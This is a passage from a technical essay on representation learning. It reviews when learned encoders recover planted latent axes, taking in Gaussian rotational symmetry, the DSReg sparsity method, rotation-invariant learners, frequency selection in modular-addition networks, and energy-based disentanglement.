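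Gaussian latents aren't sufficient either, since the forward theorem also needs the transition above. Suppose a variable flips its sign whenever it lies within one unit of zero, and then undergoes the usual shrinkage and noise. Its distribution stays Gaussian, but the Hermite components no longer shrink by ρᵏ, so the proof fails. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this example and reply that continuous motion with constant noise cannot produce such jumps.

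### What trained encoders recovered

The encoders that reached an R² above 0.999 in up to 2,048 dimensions were trained with SIGReg on worlds mixed by an invertible network of the RealNVP type. The best linear readout from the raw observations reached only 0.72 to 0.78. VICReg, a related method that constrains only variances and covariances, did equally well, as the proof would suggest. At 4,096 dimensions, both methods fell to about 0.66 with batches of 256 samples, which are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size. With batches of 1,024, SIGReg returned to 0.999.

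These encoders had an advantage because their layers mirrored the inverse of the mixing network. Klindt and colleagues chose this design so that any failure would come from optimization rather than from an encoder too weak to undo the mixing. A generic network trained on an eight-variable RealNVP world also reached 0.99, so the result doesn't depend on the matched design, at least in a small world.

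They also gave the encoder only four outputs for eight latent variables. The R² was 0.49, and the outputs were nearly linear functions of z. The encoder had kept a four-dimensional subspace intact instead of compressing the whole latent space. In a symmetric world, every four-dimensional subspace has the same loss, so the objective does not determine which one the encoder keeps.

To test the converse, they varied the latent distribution's shape from very heavy-tailed, through Laplace and Gaussian, to nearly uniform. Linear recovery peaked at the Gaussian in all four two-dimensional worlds. As the tails got heavier, VICReg's recovery fell quickly, while SIGReg's stayed close to its peak over a wider range of shapes.

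The test on images used a simulated robot arm with two joints, whose angles were the latent variables. When the experimenters drew the angles from a Gaussian and generated pairs by the rule above, R² reached 0.95. When they took the pairs from recordings of a trained controller moving the arm, R² never exceeded 0.5. This comparison needs care because the 0.5 is for predicting the representation from the angles. Predicting the angles from the representation, the usual direction, gave 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist on the controller's data when the frames were eight steps apart, and 0.71 and −0.03 when they were consecutive.

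The drop is real, but it can't be attributed to non-Gaussian latents alone. The two joints moved at different speeds, and the shoulder angle often wrapped past a half turn. The evaluation images also came from Gaussian angles in both conditions, so the encoder trained on the controller's data was tested on a different distribution.

All these scores are linear R² values, so they say nothing about the axes. Which Q ordinary training reaches is a separate empirical question.

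### Reading the axes from the observations

Zheng and colleagues' method, DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularization), starts from a representation h(z) = Qz and looks for a further rotation R that undoes the mixing. To find R, it uses the Jacobian D(z) = ∂x/∂z, the matrix of partial derivatives whose entry in row r and column i measures how strongly latent variable i affects observed variable r. The footprint of a latent variable is the set of observed variables it affects for some non-negligible set of states.

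If the candidate latents are Rh(z), the chain rule gives

∂x/∂(Rh) = D(z) Qᵀ Rᵀ.

Rotating the latents therefore mixes the columns of D, and a mixed column usually has nonzero entries wherever any of the original columns in the mix does. DSReg chooses the R that leaves the fewest active entries, meaning entries that are nonzero for a non-negligible set of states.

One of the paper's own examples has two latent variables and two observed ones:

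x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂,  x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂.

The latent z₁ affects only x₁, while z₂ affects both observed variables. A 45 degree rotation replaces the latents with u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

| | z₁ | z₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on x₁ | 1 | cos z₂ | (1 + cos z₂)/√2 | (cos z₂ − 1)/√2 |
| Effect on x₂ | 0 | 1 + cos z₂ | (1 + cos z₂)/√2 | (1 + cos z₂)/√2 |

The planted variables have three active entries and the rotated ones have four. No other angle gives fewer active entries. A rotation can't make an entry in the first row vanish, because it would have to cancel a constant against cos z₂ for every z₂, and the entry in the second row that is zero stays zero only if the rotation doesn't mix the columns.

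The theorem needs two conditions. The first, Structural Diversity, is that no two latent variables have the same footprint, though footprints may overlap and one may contain another, as in the example. The second forbids exact cancellations within a row. A weighted sum of the row's active derivatives, with constant weights that are not all zero, cannot equal zero for almost all states. If both conditions hold, every rotation that minimizes the number of active entries recovers the planted variables up to a signed permutation.

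This follows from counting active entries. A blend's footprint is the union of its ingredients' footprints, so it is at least as large as each of them. Zheng and colleagues show that each blended coordinate can be matched with a different latent variable among its ingredients. Replacing every blend with its match can therefore remove active entries but never add them. If it removed none, each match's footprint would have to contain the footprints of all the other ingredients in its blend. A match whose footprint strictly contains none of the others involved could meet this condition only if two footprints were identical. When two variables have identical footprints, any rotation of that pair leaves the count unchanged, so the criterion can't separate them.

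Linear observations show why the second condition is necessary. If x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, the footprints are the same as before. But the 45 degree rotation makes the effect of u₂ on x₁ zero, so the planted set of variables and the rotated set each have three active entries in total. Earlier work on sparse linear mixing avoided such ties by requiring footprints to differ in at least two observed variables.

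DSReg gets its axes from the coordinates of the observations, which it takes as given and whose special status it transfers to the latents. With images, it relies on pixels being separate places. Zheng and colleagues report that dense random projections of the observed variables destroy the footprints, which is expected because each projected variable then depends on nearly everything.

### How well DSReg works

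The true Jacobian is unknown in practice, so DSReg estimates it from local regressions. It picks reference points in the representation, finds the nearest neighbours of each, and fits a linear regression from the representation to the observations within each neighbourhood. It then minimizes the average sum of absolute values of the rotated regression coefficients instead of the number of nonzero entries, which is hard to optimize. DSReg trains no global decoder, and the paper describes it as free of reconstruction and decoders, but each local regression does predict observations from the representation.

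Replacing the count with a sum of absolute values can favor the wrong variables. In the linear example above, the sum is 3 for the planted variables and 2.83 for the rotated ones, so minimizing it selects the blend. Even in nonlinear worlds with exact Jacobians, the average MCC was 0.90 instead of 1, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to worlds where a slightly mixed rotation has the smallest sum. On the same representations, principal component analysis scored 0.62, the ICA algorithm FastICA and the factor-analysis rotation Varimax both scored 0.64, and the unrotated representation scored 0.65. None of these alternatives uses the observations.

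In controlled worlds with up to 128 latent variables, DSReg recovered the variables nearly perfectly when their footprints were clearly different, nested, or different in just one observed variable. When pairs of variables shared a footprint, it found the plane of each pair but not the axes within it. Another experiment blended linear and nonlinear observation functions. DSReg failed when the functions were fully linear, but its MCC passed 0.9 when the nonlinear share was about 10% and levelled off near its maximum at about 35%.

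In the two eight-factor image worlds from the first section, DSReg raised the MCC from about 0.6 to 0.96, matching the best rotation that Zheng and colleagues could fit using the true latents. In one world, each latent variable set the intensity of its own coloured region, and in the other, each moved one object along its own lane. Both worlds give every variable its own part of the image, which is close to ideal for the method.

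The experimenters used 3DShapes, a standard collection of rendered scenes that they did not design. Six factors control the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. The experimenters drew the factors from Gaussians and converted the values to the available settings. The MCC rose from 0.64 to 0.92. An older sparse-ICA criterion, applied to the same estimated Jacobians, reached 0.76. The β-VAE, a generative model often used to find separate factors, scored 0.27, but the experimenters trained it on single images instead of pairs and did not tune it on this dataset.

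The weakest result came from dSprites, a collection of images of one white shape that varies in form, size, orientation and position. DSReg reached an MCC of 0.60, which still beat β-VAEs with tuned penalties. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak result to the encoder, whose linear R² was only about 0.53. With that R², no rotation can give an MCC above 0.73, and the limit is lower if the encoder captured some factors much better than others. Overlapping footprints may also contribute. If a shape can appear anywhere in the image, its horizontal and vertical positions affect almost the same pixels, and so do its size and orientation.

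Estimation also limits the method in large worlds. Each neighbourhood must contain more points than there are latent variables, and by default it contains 1.5 times as many. In a synthetic world with known footprints, the MCC fell from 0.85 at 128 variables to 0.82 at 2,048, which is still far above chance.

On image encoders, modules limited to a few coordinates improved less than MCC did. A simple controller's error fell from 0.63 to 0.52, and the R² of five-step predictions rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

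DSReg shows that observations can contain enough information to find the axes of a Gaussian world, but not that ordinary training uses this information. The LeJEPA encoders had access to the same images, and their coordinates remained mixed until a separate procedure rotated them.

### Are real latent variables Gaussian?

Klindt and colleagues offer two reasons to expect Gaussian latents, and call them "arguments rather than evidence". The first is that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it assumes the least. This is a reason for a modeller to choose it when nothing else is known, but it doesn't show that the world's latents are Gaussian. The second is that the variables that matter for a task are often aggregates of many small ones, which tend towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

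That is plausible for quantities such as the total force of many collisions, where the contributions are only weakly dependent and of similar size. It is much less plausible for whether a door is open, which has two values, or for the position of an object confined to a room. Aggregation also makes the axes harder to define, even as it brings the world closer to the theorem's assumptions. Aggregates that share some of their parts are correlated. If they are jointly Gaussian, there are infinitely many ways to combine them into independent weighted sums, and their distribution gives no evidence for any one of these.

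Some variables cannot be Gaussian because their values lie on a curved surface. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) gives two examples. A viewing direction is a point on a sphere, and the configuration of a two-joint arm is a point on a torus, because each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn. The paper extends the identifiability theory to latents on such surfaces, where random motion along the surface generates the pairs.

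The robot arm experiment also shows that a distribution depends partly on how the data are collected. The same arm's angles were Gaussian under one sampling scheme and clearly non-Gaussian under another. Klindt and colleagues therefore suggest collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, rather than from an agent that pursues goals.

Natural photographs have no planted variables to check, so Klindt and colleagues tested how well a linear readout could detect annotated properties such as pose, colour and background. LeJEPA averaged 67.7% on nine properties, compared with 62.8% and 58.9% for two other methods trained on the same images, 54.5% for a randomly initialized network, and 50% for chance. This suggests that LeJEPA makes these properties somewhat easier to read linearly, but a method could do that whether or not the underlying variables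 were Gaussian.

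## Which rotation does training pick when nothing in the data distinguishes them?

An encoder that recovers a Gaussian world up to rotation still computes h(z) = Qz for one particular matrix Q. We can describe which Q to expect from two symmetry arguments, without analyzing how training proceeds. The first is based on rotating the planted variables, and the second on rotating the neurons.

### The hidden-rotation control

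Suppose an experimenter generates data from Gaussian latent variables z and trains an encoder on the data. She then draws a rotation R uniformly at random, reflections included, keeps it secret, and redefines the planted variables as v = Rz. This changes neither the data nor the network. The new definition is as valid as the original because, as the first section showed, Gaussian latent variables and their rotated copies explain the same data equally well.

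Since z = Rᵀv, the representation is h = QRᵀv. Q depends on the data, the initial weights and the training procedure, but not on R. Multiplying a fixed orthogonal matrix by a uniformly random one gives a uniformly random orthogonal matrix, so QRᵀ is uniformly random whatever Q is. The MCC against v therefore has exactly the same distribution as for a random rotation. This holds for every learner, even one with unlimited data and computing power, because nothing it receives depends on R.

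If a network aligns with the axes of z more closely than expected by chance, something other than the distribution must distinguish those axes, such as the mixing map, the task or coordinates that change at different rates. In many toy models, the experimenter also feeds z to the network directly, so any operation the first layer applies to each coordinate separately acts on the planted axes.

In some synthetic worlds, z is first multiplied by a random rotation, which builds the control into the data. If z is Gaussian, no learner can recover the axes better than chance on average across random rotations. A high average score would suggest a leak or a programming error.

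The control makes the earlier comparison with randomly rotated copies of z an exact test. If training is equally likely to produce any rotation, then with 999 copies the score against z is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores. The test is demanding in two dimensions, where the angle between a random rotation and the nearest signed permutation is uniform between 0 and 45 degrees. A single run is therefore significant at the 5% level only if it lands within 2.25 degrees of the axes, which requires an MCC above 0.999.

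For uniform or Laplace variables, random rotations still supply a chance level for the score, but they don't show that the axes are unrecoverable.

### Rotating the neurons

The second argument leaves the latent variables alone. Take a linear hidden layer with weights W, and let V be the weights with which the next layer reads it. The network's output depends only on the product VW, so replacing W by SW and V by VSᵀ changes nothing, for any orthogonal S. Gradient descent preserves this relation. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to VW, the gradients for the two layers are

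∇_W = VᵀG,  ∇_V = GWᵀ.

At the rotated weights, the gradients are SVᵀG and GWᵀSᵀ, which are the original gradients rotated in the same way as the weights. The second network therefore remains a rotated copy of the first after every training step. This property is called equivariance. Jackson (2023), in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer*, points out that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have the same symmetry. If one rotates the embeddings and makes compensating rotations in every layer that reads or writes them, the original and rotated networks give identical outputs at every step of stochastic gradient descent.

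If the initial weights W are independent Gaussians of equal variance, then W and SW are equally likely starting points for any rotation S, so a trained layer and its rotated copy are equally likely results. Averaged over random initializations, the neurons' coordinates are no different from any other directions, and the layer has no privileged basis.

Activation functions that act on each neuron separately break this symmetry, as the first section explained, and so do several other common training choices. The Adam optimizer scales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history. An L1 penalty is a sum of absolute values, and rotation changes that sum. Noise whose variance differs from neuron to neuron also singles out the neurons' coordinates, as does initializing at the identity matrix.

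Both arguments constrain the matrix Q. Rotating the neurons multiplies Q on the left, and rotating the latent variables multiplies it on the right. The uniform distribution is the only one unchanged by every rotation on the left, and also the only one unchanged by every rotation on the right. Either symmetry alone therefore makes Q uniformly random. Alignment above chance requires special directions among the latent variables, special directions among the neurons, and a training process that connects them.

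This may explain why the LeJEPA encoders scored no better than random rotations in Zheng and colleagues' image worlds. The images distinguished the planted axes from other directions, but LeJEPA's loss did not distinguish the output coordinate axes. Conversely, when a layer with elementwise activations receives a randomly rotated Gaussian input, the activations distinguish the neuron axes, but nothing distinguishes the planted directions.

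### One run and many seeds

Equivariance makes all rotations of a result equally likely before training starts. Each run ends at one of them, and the initial weights determine which.

A single two-dimensional run can learn axes close to the planted ones by luck. If the experimenter reuses its seed in later experiments, the same chance result may recur and look like a replication. Showing that training favors a particular rotation requires runs from multiple independent seeds.

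A useful statistic for such a collection is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries in a row of Q. It equals 1 for a signed permutation and averages 3/(d + 2) for a random rotation, which is 0.3 for eight variables. If the average over many seeds is clearly above 3/(d + 2), that indicates a preference for the axes, even if no single run comes close to them.

### How many examples a sparse target takes

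Learning theorists have used the same symmetry to study how many examples a learner needs when only a few of its inputs matter. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input together leaves its predictions unchanged. For learners with random initial weights, only the distribution of predictions must stay the same.

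A neural network with a fully connected first layer meets this definition if its first-layer weights start from a rotation-symmetric distribution and it is trained with gradient descent. The input x enters the network only through dot products w · x, and the gradient for w is a multiple of x. Rotating all the inputs therefore rotates all the first-layer weights and leaves the dot products unchanged. Activation functions in the hidden layers don't affect this, because they act after the dot products. Such a network can have special neurons without any special input directions. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) show in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that Adam does not preserve this invariance.

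Ng considered a label that depends only on whether the first of d features exceeds a threshold. He proved that for every rotation-invariant learner, there is a problem of this kind on which it needs at least on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with d. In his experiments with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 version's error stayed very low with up to 1,000 features, while the rotation-invariant L2 version's error quickly approached 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

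*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) shows that when inputs are Gaussian and the label exactly equals one of d features, a rotation-invariant learner has an expected average loss of at least (1 − n/d)² after n examples. A learner that uses the coordinates needs only one example, because it can pick out the coordinate that equals the label.

That bound falls to zero once there are as many examples as features. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that noise restores the gap in a problem where the label is the first feature plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in classification, where s of the d features determine the probability of each label.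 A learner that receives the exact probabilities can recover the target from more than d examples without using the coordinates. If it receives only labels drawn with those probabilities, the randomness of the draws has the same effect as noise.

| Problem with d features and n examples | Any rotation-invariant learner | A simple learner that uses the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one feature | Needs at least order d/ε examples in the worst case | Needs order log d examples |
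| One feature, no noise, Gaussian inputs | Loss at least (1 − n/d)² | No loss after one example |
| One feature plus noise | Error at least (1 − 1/d) · σ²/(σ² + n/d) | Error of order σ² log d / n |
| Random labels, s relevant features | Excess risk at least of order (d − 1)/n | Excess risk of order s log d / n |

When n is much larger than dσ², the bound for the noisy problem is about dσ²/n. To reach a given error, an invariant learner then needs d/log d times as many examples as the other learner, up to a constant factor. With 1,024 features, d/log d is about 150. In simulations of this size, Warmuth and colleagues found that gradient descent and ridge regression matched the lower bound.

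The proof uses the same idea as the hidden-rotation control. If the input distribution is rotation-symmetric, a rotation-invariant learner has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem. Its expected loss on the original problem therefore equals its average over random rotations, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best predictor that isn't told the axes.

A small change to the network removes the invariance. Warmuth and colleagues replace every first-layer weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and train the two factors by gradient descent. The effective step for wᵢ is then proportional to uᵢ² + vᵢ², so weights that have started to grow change faster, while the rest stay near zero. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images whose pixel values are far from symmetric. Both kinds of network classified 85% of the test images correctly. When they added as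 many noise pixels as real ones, the product network still reached 85%, but the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 71%.

These results rule out a built-in preference for coordinates, but an invariant learner can still discover axes from the data. Ng's list of invariant methods includes any algorithm that first applies independent component analysis, which finds the axes of non-Gaussian variables whatever their orientation. Warmuth and colleagues give a simpler example: if the relevant feature has twice the scale of the others, an invariant learner can find it as the first principal component. Symmetric Gaussian variables have no such axes to find. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent can still learn a function of z₁ alone from labels, but it learns a function of (z₁ + z₂)/√2 just as readily, because it has no bias towards functions that are sparse in the planted variables.

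### Addition modulo a prime

The argument also holds without Gaussian variables or continuous rotations, and its clearest discrete case is addition modulo a prime p. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. It receives each number as a list of p entries, with a one in that number's position and zeros elsewhere, so the input contains no information about which numbers are close together.

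Small networks solve this task with waves. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers with p = 113 and reverse-engineered the result. The networks showed grokking, meaning that they fitted the training examples early and generalized to new ones much later. The trained network represents a by cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few frequencies k, and b in the same way. It combines them with trigonometric identities and gives every possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of terms

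cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. Frequencies k and p − k describe the same wave, so with p = 113 there are 56 to choose from.

Multiplying every number by the same nonzero u, modulo p, maps the addition table to itself, since ua + ub = u(a + b). A wave of frequency k in the new labels, cos(2πk(ua)/p), is a wave of frequency ku in the old ones. Because p is prime, for any two nonzero frequencies there is a u that turns one into the other. With p = 113, multiplying by 59 turns frequency 14 into 35. It also turns the full set that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network, {14, 35, 41, 42, 52}, into {8, 17, 31, 35, 46}. If the relabelling makes no difference to training, these two sets are equally likely, and every nonzero frequency has the same chance of appearing across seeds.

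Training respects this symmetry, because relabelling the numbers only reorders the network's input and output positions. If the initial weights for all the positions have the same distribution, the reordered weights are as likely as the original ones. Neither the activation functions nor Adam breaks the symmetry. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) notes that Adam is equivariant under reorderings and sign flips of coordinates, though not under general rotations.

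Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the pairs. Relabelling turns one selection into another that is equally likely, so the prediction is exact only if each seed draws new training pairs as well as new weights. A single fixed selection may favor some frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of this sampling on the gradient averages to zero over random selections, at least while the weights are small.

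The symmetry also explains why simplicity can't favor a low frequency here. A wave with one cycle is smoother than a wave with 14 only when the numbers are in their usual order, and the inputs don't encode that order. If the network received the number *a* as a position on a scale, the symmetry would be gone, and a preference for smooth functions could affect which frequency training picks.

### The frequencies that networks learn

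Nanda and colleagues list the frequencies for five runs that differ only in their seed: {14, 35, 41, 42, 52}, {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. These 20 choices include 17 different frequencies. Sets of the same sizes drawn at random from the 56 possible frequencies would include 17.4 different ones on average.

Six more one-layer networks, trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs, fit the prediction of a uniform choice less well. Together with the first five, they use 42 frequencies counting repeats, but only 25 different ones. Random sets would include about 30, so the shortfall is about 2.5 standard deviations. The prediction applies to independent seeds, so networks that started from the same initial weights could produce such repeats even if no frequency has an advantage overall. A sample this small could reveal a strong preference for one frequency, but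 it can't establish that the choice is uniform.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of tasks, in which networks learn to combine elements of finite groups. The networks consistently used the same general algorithm, but which components they learned, how many, and in what order varied between seeds. In networks with many neurons, a single run can show nearly the whole distribution of components. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) reports nearly equal numbers of neurons for every frequency, with both ReLU and quadratic activations.

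The variation between seeds is also a baseline for comparing training methods. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured the correlation between the outputs of different networks on addition modulo 31. It was 0.446 for networks with the same learning rule and training pairs but different initial weights, and between 0.427 and 0.467 for networks with different learning rules. A researcher who trained one network per rule could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the rule.

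Wang and colleagues show how the symmetry appears in the equations of training. For one hidden neuron, let u_r, v_r and w_r be the strengths, as complex numbers, of frequency r in its weights for a, for b and for the output. With small weights and the full addition table, they evolve approximately as

du_r/dt = C · w_r · v̄_r − λu_r,

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Similar equations hold for v_r and w_r. The frequencies do not interact, and C and λ are the same for all of them, so only the initial weights can give one frequency an advantage. Growth accelerates as the strengths increase, which lets a small initial lead become dominance.

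He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Each neuron tends to end up with a frequency that starts with a large magnitude and with its input and output waves nearly in step. In their 512-neuron network trained with p = 23, each neuron ended with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

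A second symmetry shifts the phase φ of a neuron's input wave, cos(2πka/p + φ). Adding s to both inputs and 2s to the answer maps the task to itself, and it moves the input phase by 2πks/p and the output phase by twice as much. As s varies, the input phase moves through p evenly spaced steps, which are 15.7 degrees apart for p = 23. Phases that differ by a whole number of steps are equally likely across seeds. The rule that the output phase is twice the input phase still holds after every such shift, and He and colleagues found that their neurons followed it.

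Within each frequency, He and colleagues found that the neurons' phases φ were spread almost evenly around the circle. The average sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all close to zero. If the neurons had settled only on pure cosines and pure sines, their phases would be multiples of 90 degrees, and the average of cos 4φ would be 1. The neurons therefore did not settle on any pair of axes within the plane that the task determines for each frequency.

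The even spread also helps the network compute the answer. With ω = 2πk/p and quadratic activations, a neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets favors the correct answer. The other two depend on φ and cancel when the phases are evenly spread.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of these observations for networks with quadratic activations trained on the complete table of any finite commutative group. If the initial weights are uniform on a sphere, each neuron's final frequency is uniformly distributed over all the nontrivial frequencies, and its phase is uniform and independent of the frequency. Symmetry alone implies that the frequencies are equally likely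 when the modulus is prime, but not when it is composite.

Modulo 66, for example, multiplication can be reversed only if the multiplier shares no factor with 66, and such a multiplication preserves the factors that a frequency shares with 66. The 33 frequencies therefore fall into seven classes, and symmetry requires equal chances only within each class. Frequency 33 distinguishes only odd numbers from even ones, and no relabelling turns it into frequency 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) counted the frequencies that networks learned over 500 seeds per architecture and found that, modulo 66, some coarser patterns like this one were more likely to appear than others. The theorem's assumptions exclude the transformers and multilayer networks used there, so the result does not contradict it. This preference can reflect a real bias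 of training, unlike a preference modulo a prime.

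## Can activation functions and energy penalties line neurons up with variables?

Many network layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and training often penalizes large activations or weights. Neither the ReLU nor the penalties refer to the planted variables, but together they can make the total penalty smallest when the network carries the information with one variable per neuron. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved this for independent variables with a limited range. They took the idea from neuroscience, since biological neurons can't fire at a negative rate and use energy to fire.

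### Why a mixed neuron costs more

Suppose a neuron computes h = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b, where z₁ and z₂ are independent, have mean zero and variance σ², and range from −a to a. To keep h from going negative, the bias b must cover the worst case, in which both terms reach their minimum together. Independence guarantees that this case occurs, so the smallest possible bias is a(|w₁| + |w₂|). The neuron's energy, meaning its average squared activity, is then

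E[h²] = σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + a²(|w₁| + |w₂|)².

Two separate neurons with weights w₁ and w₂ would need biases of only a|w₁| and a|w₂|. Their combined energy is lower than the original neuron's by 2a²|w₁w₂|, which is positive whenever the original neuron mixes the variables. So if the layer's total variance is fixed, each neuron in a minimum-energy solution carries at most one variable, though several neurons may carry the same one.

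At unit gain, the weights are cos t and sin t, where t is the neuron's angle to the first axis. For uniform variables on the square [−1, 1]², the energy is 1/3 + 1 + |sin 2t|. That gives 1/3 + 1 for a neuron aligned with an axis and 1/3 + 2 for one at 45 degrees. Near either axis, the energy rises in proportion to the neuron's tilt from it, so a tilt of one degree adds 0.035.

On the unit disc, z₁ and z₂ are no longer independent, and every direction has the same minimum, −1, and the same variance, 1/4. The energy is therefore 1/4 + 1 at every angle, and the preference for the axes disappears. On a diamond with its corners on the axes, the preference reverses.

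| Uniform distribution over | Energy of an aligned neuron | Energy at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Square [−1, 1]² | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Unit disc | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Diamond \|z₁\| + \|z₂\| ≤ 1 | 1.17 | 0.67 |

A penalty on absolute activity, the usual way to encourage sparsity, has a different effect. When the variables are uniform on the square, a neuron that may go negative has an average absolute activity of 0.50 along an axis and 0.47 at 45 degrees, so the penalty is lower for the blend. Whittington and colleagues tried such penalties at several strengths, and none separated uniform variables. For two Laplace variables of variance one, the averages are 0.71 and 0.75, so the penalty is lower along the axes.

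### From the theorem to trained networks

A layer with fixed total variance can still leave some variables out. Whittington and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, in which the observations x = Dz must be exactly recoverable from the layer by a linear readout. The theorem also requires that the columns of D be orthogonal and equal in length, and that the squared readout weights have a fixed sum. Under these conditions, the minimum-energy layer represents every variable, still with at most one per neuron, even though its inputs are only mixtures of the variables.

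In one test, a linear network with 188 hidden neurons received six uniform variables mixed by a random rotation. Each of the five seeds used a new rotation, so the input coordinates could not reveal the axes. The neurons specialized in single variables only when training penalized negative activity, large activity and large weights together. Without the weight penalty, a network can shrink its activity almost to nothing and compensate with large readout weights. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the variables, but when each input was cubed, only the later layers did.

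The second theorem requires every neuron to be a linear function of the variables. Whittington and colleagues added this condition in a correction, together with a counterexample on the square. The counterexample uses two neurons for each of the blends u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, one for the blend's positive part and one for its negative part. No neuron needs a bias, and subtracting one neuron of each pair from the other recovers u and v exactly. The total energy is E[u² + v²] = 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same readout norm. No non-negative code with that norm has lower energy.

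The construction works equally well at any angle, because rotation doesn't change u² + v². At that readout norm, a ReLU layer with two neurons per variable therefore has a minimum-energy solution for every rotation, so energy alone doesn't explain why the ReLU networks in the experiments separated their variables. Whittington and colleagues describe their evidence for nonlinear representations as empirical.

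### The exact condition for linear codes

Independence matters to the argument only because it guarantees that the variables reach their minima together. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a condition that can be checked on any finite dataset. They studied a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes z and then reconstructs it exactly. The network has more neurons than variables, its activity can't be negative, and it minimizes its average squared activity plus λ times its squared weights.

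To state the condition, subtract each variable's mean and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Let mⱼ be the distance from zero to the minimum of variable j, and let cⱼₖ be the covariance of variables j and k. Every optimal code has at most one variable per neuron exactly when, for every weight vector w with at least two nonzero entries,

(minᵢ w · z⁽ⁱ⁾)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖcⱼₖ > Σⱼ wⱼ²mⱼ²,

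where i runs over the data points. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, and the second is the variance that correlation adds to it. The right side is the sum of the squared biases of separate neurons. The strength λ doesn't appear, because separate neurons already minimize the weight penalty for a given size of encoding.

The condition also has a geometric form. Let F be the matrix with mⱼ² on the diagonal and −cⱼₖ elsewhere. The inequality holds for every w exactly when the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 lies within the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. If F has a negative eigenvalue, the curve is unbounded and some mixing always lowers the energy penalty.

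For the square, disc and diamond in the table, the ellipse is the unit circle. It fits inside the square, coincides with the edge of the disc and sticks out of the diamond. Correlation tilts the ellipse but never pushes it outside the box with half-widths mⱼ. Strongly correlated variables can therefore still get separate neurons, as long as all combinations of their extreme values occur.

Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differ in a single point near a corner. When the point is included, the hull encloses the ellipse, and every neuron in the optimal code lies on an axis. Removing it leaves part of the ellipse outside the hull, and some neurons then mix the two variables. Across many other datasets, the size of the largest violation predicted well how far the most mixed neuron was from an axis. A standard measure of statistical dependence between the variables did not predict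 mixing.

The next experiments tested the effect of removing corners from the data on nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a network with 25 ReLU neurons received an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output two variables, the pixel's region (one of nine) and its position within that region. Training penalized activity and weights. When all combinations of the two variables occurred equally often, the neurons separated them.

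Removing combinations from one corner of the 9 × 9 table produced mixed neurons. Removing combinations along the diagonals, or duplicating some to create a correlation, had less effect at the same level of statistical dependence. Removing just one corner combination didn't cause mixing. That fits the linear condition, under which a uniform distribution on a square can lose a corner triangle of about 7% of the square's area before mixing becomes advantageous.

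Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in two autoencoders, one for three variables and one for rendered images. Each latent coordinate in the second could take only ten values. They also trained linear recurrent networks to track an agent's position and its displacement from a reward. Separate neurons encoded position and displacement as long as some of the training rooms had randomly placed rewards. Neurons mixed the two only when every room used one of two fixed reward locations, which made some combinations of position and displacement impossible.

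### Gaussian, Laplace and exponential samples

A Gaussian variable has no minimum, so no finite bias keeps a linear neuron from going negative. But any finite sample has a minimum, and the condition applies to it. The argument below is a deduction from the theorem that Dorrell and colleagues do not report. The deduction assumes independent variables of variance one and a sample large enough for their correlations to be negligible.

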